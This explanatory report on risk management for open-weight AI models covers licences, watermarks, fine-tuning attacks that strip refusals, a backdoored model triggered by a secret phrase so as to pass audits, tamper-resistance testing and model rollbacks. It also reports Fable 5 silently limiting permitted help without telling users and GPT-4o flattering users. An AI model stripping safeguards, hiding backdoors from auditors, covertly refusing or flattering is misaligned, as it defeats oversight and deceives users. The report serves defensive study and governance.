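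With these corrections, individuals with no stated affiliation published the models that made up 34% of new-model downloads in the year to August 2025. Models from international or online groups made up 24%, those from Chinese developers 17% and those from US developers 16%. These shares don't show where the people downloading the models live.

The most popular publisher, with 16% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which mainly converts other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. Together with two similar groups, it received over 22%. Downloads from these groups aren't included in the count on the original developer's page. The year's ten most downloaded new models included another publisher's compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2, but none of Meta's own uploads.

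Annotators recorded details such as gates and model sizes for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. In 2025, models that required users to accept conditions received 2.4% of downloads, and models that also required personal information received another 1.2%. Gated models therefore made up a small share of downloads, although some people may have downloaded ungated copies to avoid the gates.

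These figures cover much more than frontier chatbots. Only about a fifth of the downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. The mean size of a downloaded model was 20.8 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, so a few very large models raised the mean.

### Licences and honest users

Some licences include an acceptable-use policy, which lists purposes that the developer forbids. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with such terms on 17.8% of models, and Google's separate policy for its Gemma models covered another 3.4%. Many other developers use standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which, according to the same paper, grants such broad rights that it leaves no legal room for limits on use.

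LLM-jp, a Japanese group that develops open models, deliberately chose the Apache 2.0 licence. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), it doubts that licence restrictions prevent misuse, since people who intend harm may ignore them. It also says that responsible users have to work around such restrictions.

Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters, so the study of refusal removal left its altered versions of Gemma 2 27B unpublished. Other people had already posted versions of the same model with its refusals removed, and the policy had no visible effect on them.

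Licences still have some value, because a company with customers and assets has reason to fear a lawsuit. But it may struggle to tell which terms apply. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models built on F5-TTS, whose code has a permissive licence but whose weights are for non-commercial use only. A business that checked only the code's licence would wrongly conclude that it could sell a product based on the models.

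### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Fine-tuning or compressing a model preserves most of its abilities, but nothing automatically copies its licence to the new model's page. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often restrictions carry over to derived models. In October 2025 they collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They used software to search the licences for restrictions on harmful use. In a check against 200 licences labelled by a person, 96% of the licences the software marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of all the restrictive ones.

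The team started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. Each step is one change, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. The share of models with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, and at that rate three steps reduce it by about four-fifths.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public record was complete and consistent enough to show which rules applied to each model. Only 38% of models one step from the original had an adequate record. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share falls below 20% there. The term makes the early steps sound better than they are, since most direct descendants already lack an adequate record.

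A missing restriction doesn't prove that anyone breached the original licence. Its terms may still apply even if the new page omits them, although no court has settled what counts as a "derivative" of a model under Creative Commons licences. The study also covers only one site at one point in time.

Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software than in AI models. Among Python packages descended from ones with strict licences, average strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 within two steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, but then roughly levelled off. Packages include a machine-readable list of the other packages they need, which files of altered weights lack. The comparison is only approximate because the two measures differ.

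Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in missing licences. Copying the terms from a model's ancestors made no difference to the horizon when the site filled fewer than half the gaps, because many families have no usable licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. When the site enforced this for 75% of the gaps, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average, though outcomes varied widely. This would help people who want to follow the rules but wouldn't stop anyone else from breaking them.

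### Models with refusals removed

The best recent count of models altered to remove refusals comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that known producers had published. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and ended up with 12,360 repositories:

- 3,471 original models with safeguards removed;
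- 8,164 compressed copies;
- 547 merged models;
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

Two-thirds of the repositories are compressed copies, so there are far fewer distinct models than repositories. The copies also make models harder to remove, because they remain after the original is deleted. A keyword search misses models with innocuous names, and a search of public pages can't find private ones.

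*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Fewer than 8% had more than 10,000 downloads, so a few popular models account for much of the total. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their counts doesn't show growth. Downloads don't show criminal use either, since novelists and security researchers also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

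Some owners of privately run models leave their servers open to the internet, and researchers can find these servers by scanning internet addresses for machines that respond like a model server. The scan misses every machine behind a firewall, and careful attackers are the least likely to leave a server open. It can reveal which model is installed, but not what the owner uses it for.

### Fingerprints in the weights

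Developers can use several techniques to recover a little of the information they lose when they publish weights. One is a fingerprint, which is meant to survive changes to the weights. For example, the developer might train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then put that question to a service that it suspects of using the model. If the service gives that answer, this is good evidence that it runs a copy or derivative, even if the developer can't see the weights. A secure hash can prove that a downloaded file is authentic, but it is of little use for finding derivatives because any change to the file produces a different hash.

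A fingerprinted model's answer to a secret question doesn't reveal who a hosting service's customers are or what they ask. If everyone downloads the same file, the answer also can't show which download the service's copy came from. *Watermarking Large Language Models and the Generated Content* (2024) describes fingerprints that distinguish between users, which would require giving each user a different version of the model. These fingerprints could help trace a leak from a gated release. Further training can erase a fingerprint, and a host that learns the secret question can block it.

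### Watermarks in the text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common method, a secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary the model should favour for the next token. Unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text of that length with 80 favoured tokens is almost five standard deviations above this, so it very likely came from the marked model.

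Hosts of closed models usually add a watermark while the model is choosing tokens. Users who run the model themselves can skip this step, so a watermark for an open-weight model has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to imitate watermarked text, or make small random changes to the weights that leave a detectable trace in its output. In 2024, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* still described watermarks in a language model's weights as technically infeasible.

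Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, showed that the main difficulty with watermarking open models is making the watermarks last. They put several watermarks into Llama 2 7B, changed the model in ways that are common on Hugging Face, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. The table shows how many of these texts the detector recognised for two of the watermarks. The detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text, so a result near 5% is no better than chance.

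| Change to the model | Trained on watermarked text | Random changes to weights (GaussMark) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Full retraining on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full retraining on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

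Compression barely affects the watermarks because it is designed to keep the model's output the same. The merging result is probably too pessimistic, since outsiders wouldn't normally have the unmarked model. Retraining is the serious problem because it is one of the most common reasons to download an open-weight model, so many honest users would remove the watermark by accident.

Marking the model more thoroughly helps somewhat. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of 40 million, the detector still recognised 79 to 84% of texts after 2,500 steps of retraining on web text, compared with 73% in the earlier experiment. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that a newer method, which changes only the model's last layer, survives retraining and paraphrasing better than its predecessors, but it leaves detection with statistical guarantees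 to future work. Without those guarantees, accusing someone based on a detector's result would be risky.

### Tracing derivatives and sharing reports

Developers can also look for derivatives directly. Many uploaders name the model they started from, and Xu and colleagues' software scored about 94% on a standard combined measure of accuracy when identifying links between public models. If an uploader hides the origin, researchers can compare the models' weights, because a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Both methods need a public copy to examine. They can show that a dangerous derivative exists, but not whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

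Information about actual use has to come from whoever runs the model. An inference host can tell the developer about misuse it finds, and developers that also sell access to their open-weight models can study abuse by their own customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends shared warnings and the use of evidence from comparable closed models. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI. Although Z.AI publishes the open-weight GLM models, both organisations accept that such methods still leave developers with incomplete information about use. If a host bans a customer, that customer may switch to a private copy, and the host can then no longer report on their use.

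Even organisations that run their own systems find monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. Much of this monitoring needs data from the running system, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have.

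Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information as a general obstacle and describe the question of who should monitor as unsettled. Both problems are worse for open-weight models, because the developer, the group that compressed the model, the inference host and the application maker may be four different organisations, and each may assume that another is monitoring.

### Repositories and inference hosts as points of control

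A repository can label or remove a model, close the uploader's account, or require downloaders to identify themselves. The effect of these measures depends on how actively the site enforces its rules. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models modified to remove refusals as violating its content policy. A flag puts a warning on the model's page rather than removing the model. Stricter enforcement would make such models harder for casual users to find, but uploaders could move to another site.

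Inference hosts have more control than repositories. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that held a workshop on open models with GitHub, says a host running a model can monitor its use much as an application's maker can. A host can also close accounts, although banned customers may find a less strict host. Applications help people find models that don't refuse requests. The search for uncensored models found 1,643 projects on GitHub that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default.

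### Hardware and well-funded users

Someone who wants to avoid all hosts needs a machine with enough memory to run the model. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 reportedly needs at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Three H100 processors would be enough and would cost about $75,000 at the earlier price of $25,000 each.

That minimum probably assumes heavy compression. The previous version, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026). If GLM-5.3 is about the same size, 217 gigabytes leaves only 2.3 bits per weight. Gloaguen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B wrote much worse text below 4 bits, although the loss may be smaller with larger models and newer methods. At the full 16 bits, a model of this size would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would take 19 H100s costing $475,000. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 1.4 terabytes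 even at 4 bits.

These costs stop most individuals, but a government or a large criminal group could pay them. Such an organisation could also get past the other controls by downloading an ungated copy or using a false name at the gate, ignoring the licence, and retraining the model to remove its refusals and any watermark. If it ran the model on its own machines, no host would see the requests. It would still need skilled staff and time, so the controls might delay it or push it towards a weaker model, but they probably wouldn't stop it.

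Tse and colleagues point out that well-funded groups can also make misuse easier for everyone else. Once a skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people without those skills can download it. They still need the hardware to run it or a host willing to do so. These barriers matter most for ordinary users of very large models and do little to prevent misuse of small models, which run on a laptop.

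*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should focus on hardware, since processors, unlike files, are physical objects that inspectors can find. It also calls for independent audits and other safeguards, because a state that can disable processors could use that power for censorship. Hardware controls could make it harder to assemble a large data centre in secret, but they would be much less useful against a group that needs only 19 processors, especially one that already owns them.

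## Removing safeguards by changing the model

Someone who can run an open-weight model can usually also change it, and people often do so to remove its refusals. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "uncensored" models. The developer's safety training adjusts the model's weights to make it likely to refuse, and further training can adjust the same weights to make refusal less likely.

Users can try to trick the filters around a hosted model but can't retrain them or switch them off. People who run a model themselves can leave out any filter that came with it.

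### The first fine-tuning experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how well refusals survive fine-tuning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API, and a 7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Llama 2. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, such as requests for help with malware or fraud. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

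| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 manipulative examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

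The third row gives the highest rate for each model across several lengths of training. The starting rates differ because each test used different background instructions.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Ten examples can't teach a model much about 11 categories of misuse, so the fine-tuning must mainly have made the model more likely to use what it had already learned.

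The results for harmless data matter more to honest users. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less cautious. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor teenagers could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

These scores mostly measure whether a model complies with requests. A model that complies with a request to design a weapon may still produce a useless design, so the danger also depends on the model's knowledge.

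### What a fine-tuning service can check

A hosted fine-tuning service keeps the altered model on its own servers, so the provider bears full responsibility for the model's safety, as *Surgery* (2026) points out. The provider can inspect the customer's data, add safety examples, test the altered model, filter its answers and close the customer's account. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this when someone fine-tunes a private copy.

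Providers usually begin by running classifiers on the uploaded data and rejecting any dataset with too much flagged content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). In 2023, OpenAI's check stopped none of the datasets that Qi and colleagues uploaded. GPT-4 flagged all 100 of their openly harmful examples, so a better classifier would have helped. But GPT-4 flagged none of their ten manipulative examples, and training on those made the model about as compliant with harmful requests as training on the openly harmful ones. OpenAI learned of these results before publication and may have improved its checks since.

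More recent evidence suggests that screening is still weak against careful attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran adversarial datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which found nothing harmful in most of them. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were adversarial, the tool flagged only ordinary examples, including a passage about people's fear of death. A classifier that judges examples one at a time can miss an attack when the harm comes from what the examples teach together.

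Adding safety examples helps but doesn't fully restore refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals with their 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) notes that providers don't normally repeat the expensive original safety training after each customer's fine-tuning.

The provider can also test the finished model, but a customer may have trained it to pass. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that behaved badly mainly when a prompt contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions without the phrase and 63.3% with it. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

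If all these checks fail, the provider still has the filters and logs around the model. A separate output classifier reads the answer and works the same way whether or not the model has lost its refusals. (A probe that reads the model's internal numbers might need adjusting, since fine-tuning changes those numbers.)

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, it used "malicious fine-tuning" to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

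OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI played this role using its own training methods. It first reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to close to zero while preserving its general abilities. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

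For biology, the model was trained to use a web browser and given specialist material to practise on, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. It was compared mainly with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that also didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

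The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in the biology comparison. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points. On most tests, however, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the model's scores on harder puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Many failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts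 when searching public code for flaws, but probably not on a live network, where defenders might notice.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had an interest in this outcome, but its test was much more demanding than counting the refusals of an unaltered model. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

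The test may still have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. A favourable result for a 2025 model is therefore little reassurance about more capable successors.

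Few developers seem to run such tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Larger models, larger gaps

OpenAI's study examined a single size of model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how the effect of removing safeguards changes with size. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate this capability as

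effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Its questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model agrees to answer. The researchers measured the two separately because a public set of real weapons questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous.

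Researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. This supports the view that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place.

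To see why the gap grows, suppose, as a simplification, that every model complies with 5% of dangerous requests before its safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Capability with safeguards | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With safeguards, the two models look almost equally harmless. A developer that tested only these versions would miss most of the difference between them.

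The real difference in knowledge may be larger than these scores suggest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. But a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones, and the formula would then overestimate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, neither of which had special protection against fine-tuning.

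Removing a model's refusals can leave it almost as useful as before, depending on the method. Fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but a method that edits the weights without further training caused almost no loss. Attackers who instead disguise their requests to get past a hosted model's filters often get worse answers, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

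### Filtering the training data

Instead of relying on refusals to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge, a developer could try not to teach it that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

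The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 to 9% of the total. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on a test of the dangerous topics, and no better than chance on one version of it. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), whereas earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid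 circuit breaking, one of the earlier defences.

Even 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so computing costs would deter few attackers. Good training material may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable help from experts. Nobody knows how well this would stop attackers, partly because the experiments used fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

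A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model with a search tool could find such text on its own.

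O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this case, because a person with the same search tool could read the paper directly. But a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine several papers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a subject may also search better than one without that training, but they know of no direct test with large models.

A host could make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive biology out of a model's weights and connecting only verified researchers to a separate database that contains it. This would extend the identity tiers that some hosts already use. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what users put in the prompt.

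Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology. The most likely explanation is that important facts appear in many documents, so a model can still learn them from half a dataset, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole topic.

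Filtering training data works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model needs precise facts to give good advice on virology, but it can be abusive without any special knowledge. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing whole documents discards useful text along with the dangerous parts, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens.

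O'Brien and colleagues' results may not apply to frontier models. Their models were small, were weaker than other open models of the same size, and had not been trained as chatbots. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

### Why tests of tamper resistance can mislead

Other researchers try to protect a finished model by changing its weights so that harmful fine-tuning works poorly. They often measure success by how much fine-tuning the model withstands. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this measure. If *L*ₜ is the model's expected error on the attacker's examples after *t* steps of attack *A*, and *ε* is the error at which the attack counts as successful, then

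resistance to *A* = the smallest *t* for which *L*ₜ ≤ *ε*.

The result of a test of a model's safeguards depends on the attack as well as the model. Suppose a model withstands 5,000 steps of one attack but only 50 of another. A researcher who tries only the first will report that the model resists 5,000 steps, but an attacker can choose the second. Failed attacks therefore can't prove that a model is safe, and they are weaker evidence when the people testing a defence also invented it.

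Defences against the removal of safeguards have repeatedly failed under later testing. In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented TAR as the first defence to withstand rigorous attacks by its own developers. That December, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, this work showed that small changes to an attacker's settings can defeat such defences. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments, partly because it had also made models less fluent in earlier tests.

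Chance can change the result too. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which researchers control with a number called a seed. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that its defence, RepNoise, is very sensitive to the seed. With one seed, it withstood three passes through the attacker's data, but with another, the same attack succeeded in one pass.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. It gives harmfulness scores, where lower is better, for the defences RepNoise and BECON after an attack.

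| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

The paper's main results used only the first of three seeds, with which RepNoise looked better than BECON. BECON did better with the other two. Three seeds are few, but they show that one run isn't enough to tell which defence is stronger.

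An attacker may not need fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that many defences are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, although the model may already have the knowledge. In its tests, simpler, well-known attacks on protected models raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

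Researchers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Shared tests should make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures both harmfulness and general ability after an attack. Both are needed because a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense poses little threat. Casper and colleagues want tests to cover more kinds of change, including merging, compression and distillation, which researchers have rarely used to attack these defences.

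It may also be impossible to make tampering expensive enough to deter attackers. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make tampering burdensome.

### What developers need to test

The developer of an open-weight model needs to assess the most dangerous version that a plausible attacker could make from it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise says that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of changes, including fine-tuning. The original model's refusal rate is a poor measure of this risk. A better test is to remove the refusals, add relevant training, and give the model a browser and other tools. The developer also has to decide how much money and skill to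 assume the attacker has, since a student and a government could produce very different versions.

Evaluators can assess a hosted model as people will use it, with its filters, account checks and monitoring in place. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, but its host's classifiers stop nearly every attempt to get that help, hosting the model might be acceptable while publishing its weights would not. If the host offers fine-tuning, its tests must also cover the versions that customers could create.

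Hosts still have reasons to test altered versions. If someone stole the weights, the filters would no longer protect anyone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of attacks that use only prompts, so changing the weights in private can help a host anticipate how its model might respond to untried jailbreaks.

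Worst-case tests of open-weight models also become outdated, because attackers can later apply better training methods, new data and more capable software tools to the same weights. A host can repeat its tests and strengthen its filters as these improvements appear. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for them before release, when it can only guess how large they will be.

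## Repairing or withdrawing a model after release

A developer that discovers a flaw after release can repair the model or take it away from its users. There are five main measures:

- A repair changes the model or its safeguards while people go on using it.
- A rollback puts an earlier version back.
- A suspension stops access for a time.
- A retirement ends access for good, usually on an announced date and because a newer model has replaced the old one.
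- A takedown removes a model's page or files from a site.

One incident can involve several of these measures. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, repaired its safeguards and then restored it. The table shows roughly how far such measures reach in each channel.

| Channel | How long a change takes | Whom it reaches | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot or API | Hours to switch a model off or change its instructions; days or weeks to train a new classifier or new weights | All users, though customers on an older version may miss a change to the weights | Nothing, once the developer switches the model off |
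| Another company's cloud platform | Until the cloud company makes the change | The platform's customers | The old version, until then |
| Code editor that calls a hosted model | The same as for the model's host | The editor's users | The editor, often with a different model |
| Customer's own infrastructure | Until the customer installs or deletes something | That customer | The old version, for as long as the customer keeps it |
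| Application or firmware with the weights on the device | Often weeks, as devices update | Devices that go online and accept the update | The old model on all other devices |
| Open repository | Minutes to remove a page | People who haven't yet downloaded the model | Every existing copy and derivative |
| Inference host | Hours, once the host decides | That host's customers | Copies at other hosts and on private machines |

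### How repairs spread

The quickest way to repair a hosted model is to change its system prompt, the instructions the host places before every conversation. The change can apply from the next request. A new classifier takes longer because the developer has to train it and check that it doesn't block too much. Retraining the model is usually slowest, and it can cause unintended changes in behaviour.

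Some hosts release a model with repairs already planned. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which the company says let people use the model while it kept working on its safeguards. Complaints led to another change soon after launch. Fable 5 had been limiting its help with frontier language model development without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible.

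Even on the developer's own servers, a repair may not reach every customer. Businesses often request a dated version of a model, such as "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", because they have tested their product with it and don't want its behaviour to change. If the developer fixes a flaw by retraining, the fix goes into a new version, and these customers keep the flaw until they switch. A classifier works outside the weights, so the developer can apply it to both old and new versions.

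The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and can't make people install it. Existing derivatives don't get the correction automatically. Anyone who fine-tuned the flawed version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected one, and anyone who compressed that derivative has to compress the new version. If 60% of the people at each of these two steps did the work, and 60% of users then downloaded the result, only about 22% of users (0.6³) would get the repair.

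Whether users update also depends on the type of flaw. If a model is easily fooled by hostile text in a project, its users are the victims and have a good reason to update. But if the model explains how to make a weapon, the people most likely to misuse the old version will keep it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

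OpenAI says it changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. This was much faster than retraining, since OpenAI still had the old weights and knew how they behaved.

OpenAI also explained how it had missed the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

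ChatGPT's users had the old version back about four days after the update. If OpenAI had published the flawed weights, it could have replaced the file on its own page within minutes, but everyone who had already downloaded it would have had to replace their own copy. Neither a rollback nor a replacement file could undo decisions people had made on the model's advice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

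Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both models.

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through AWS. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on June 11. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down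 voluntarily.

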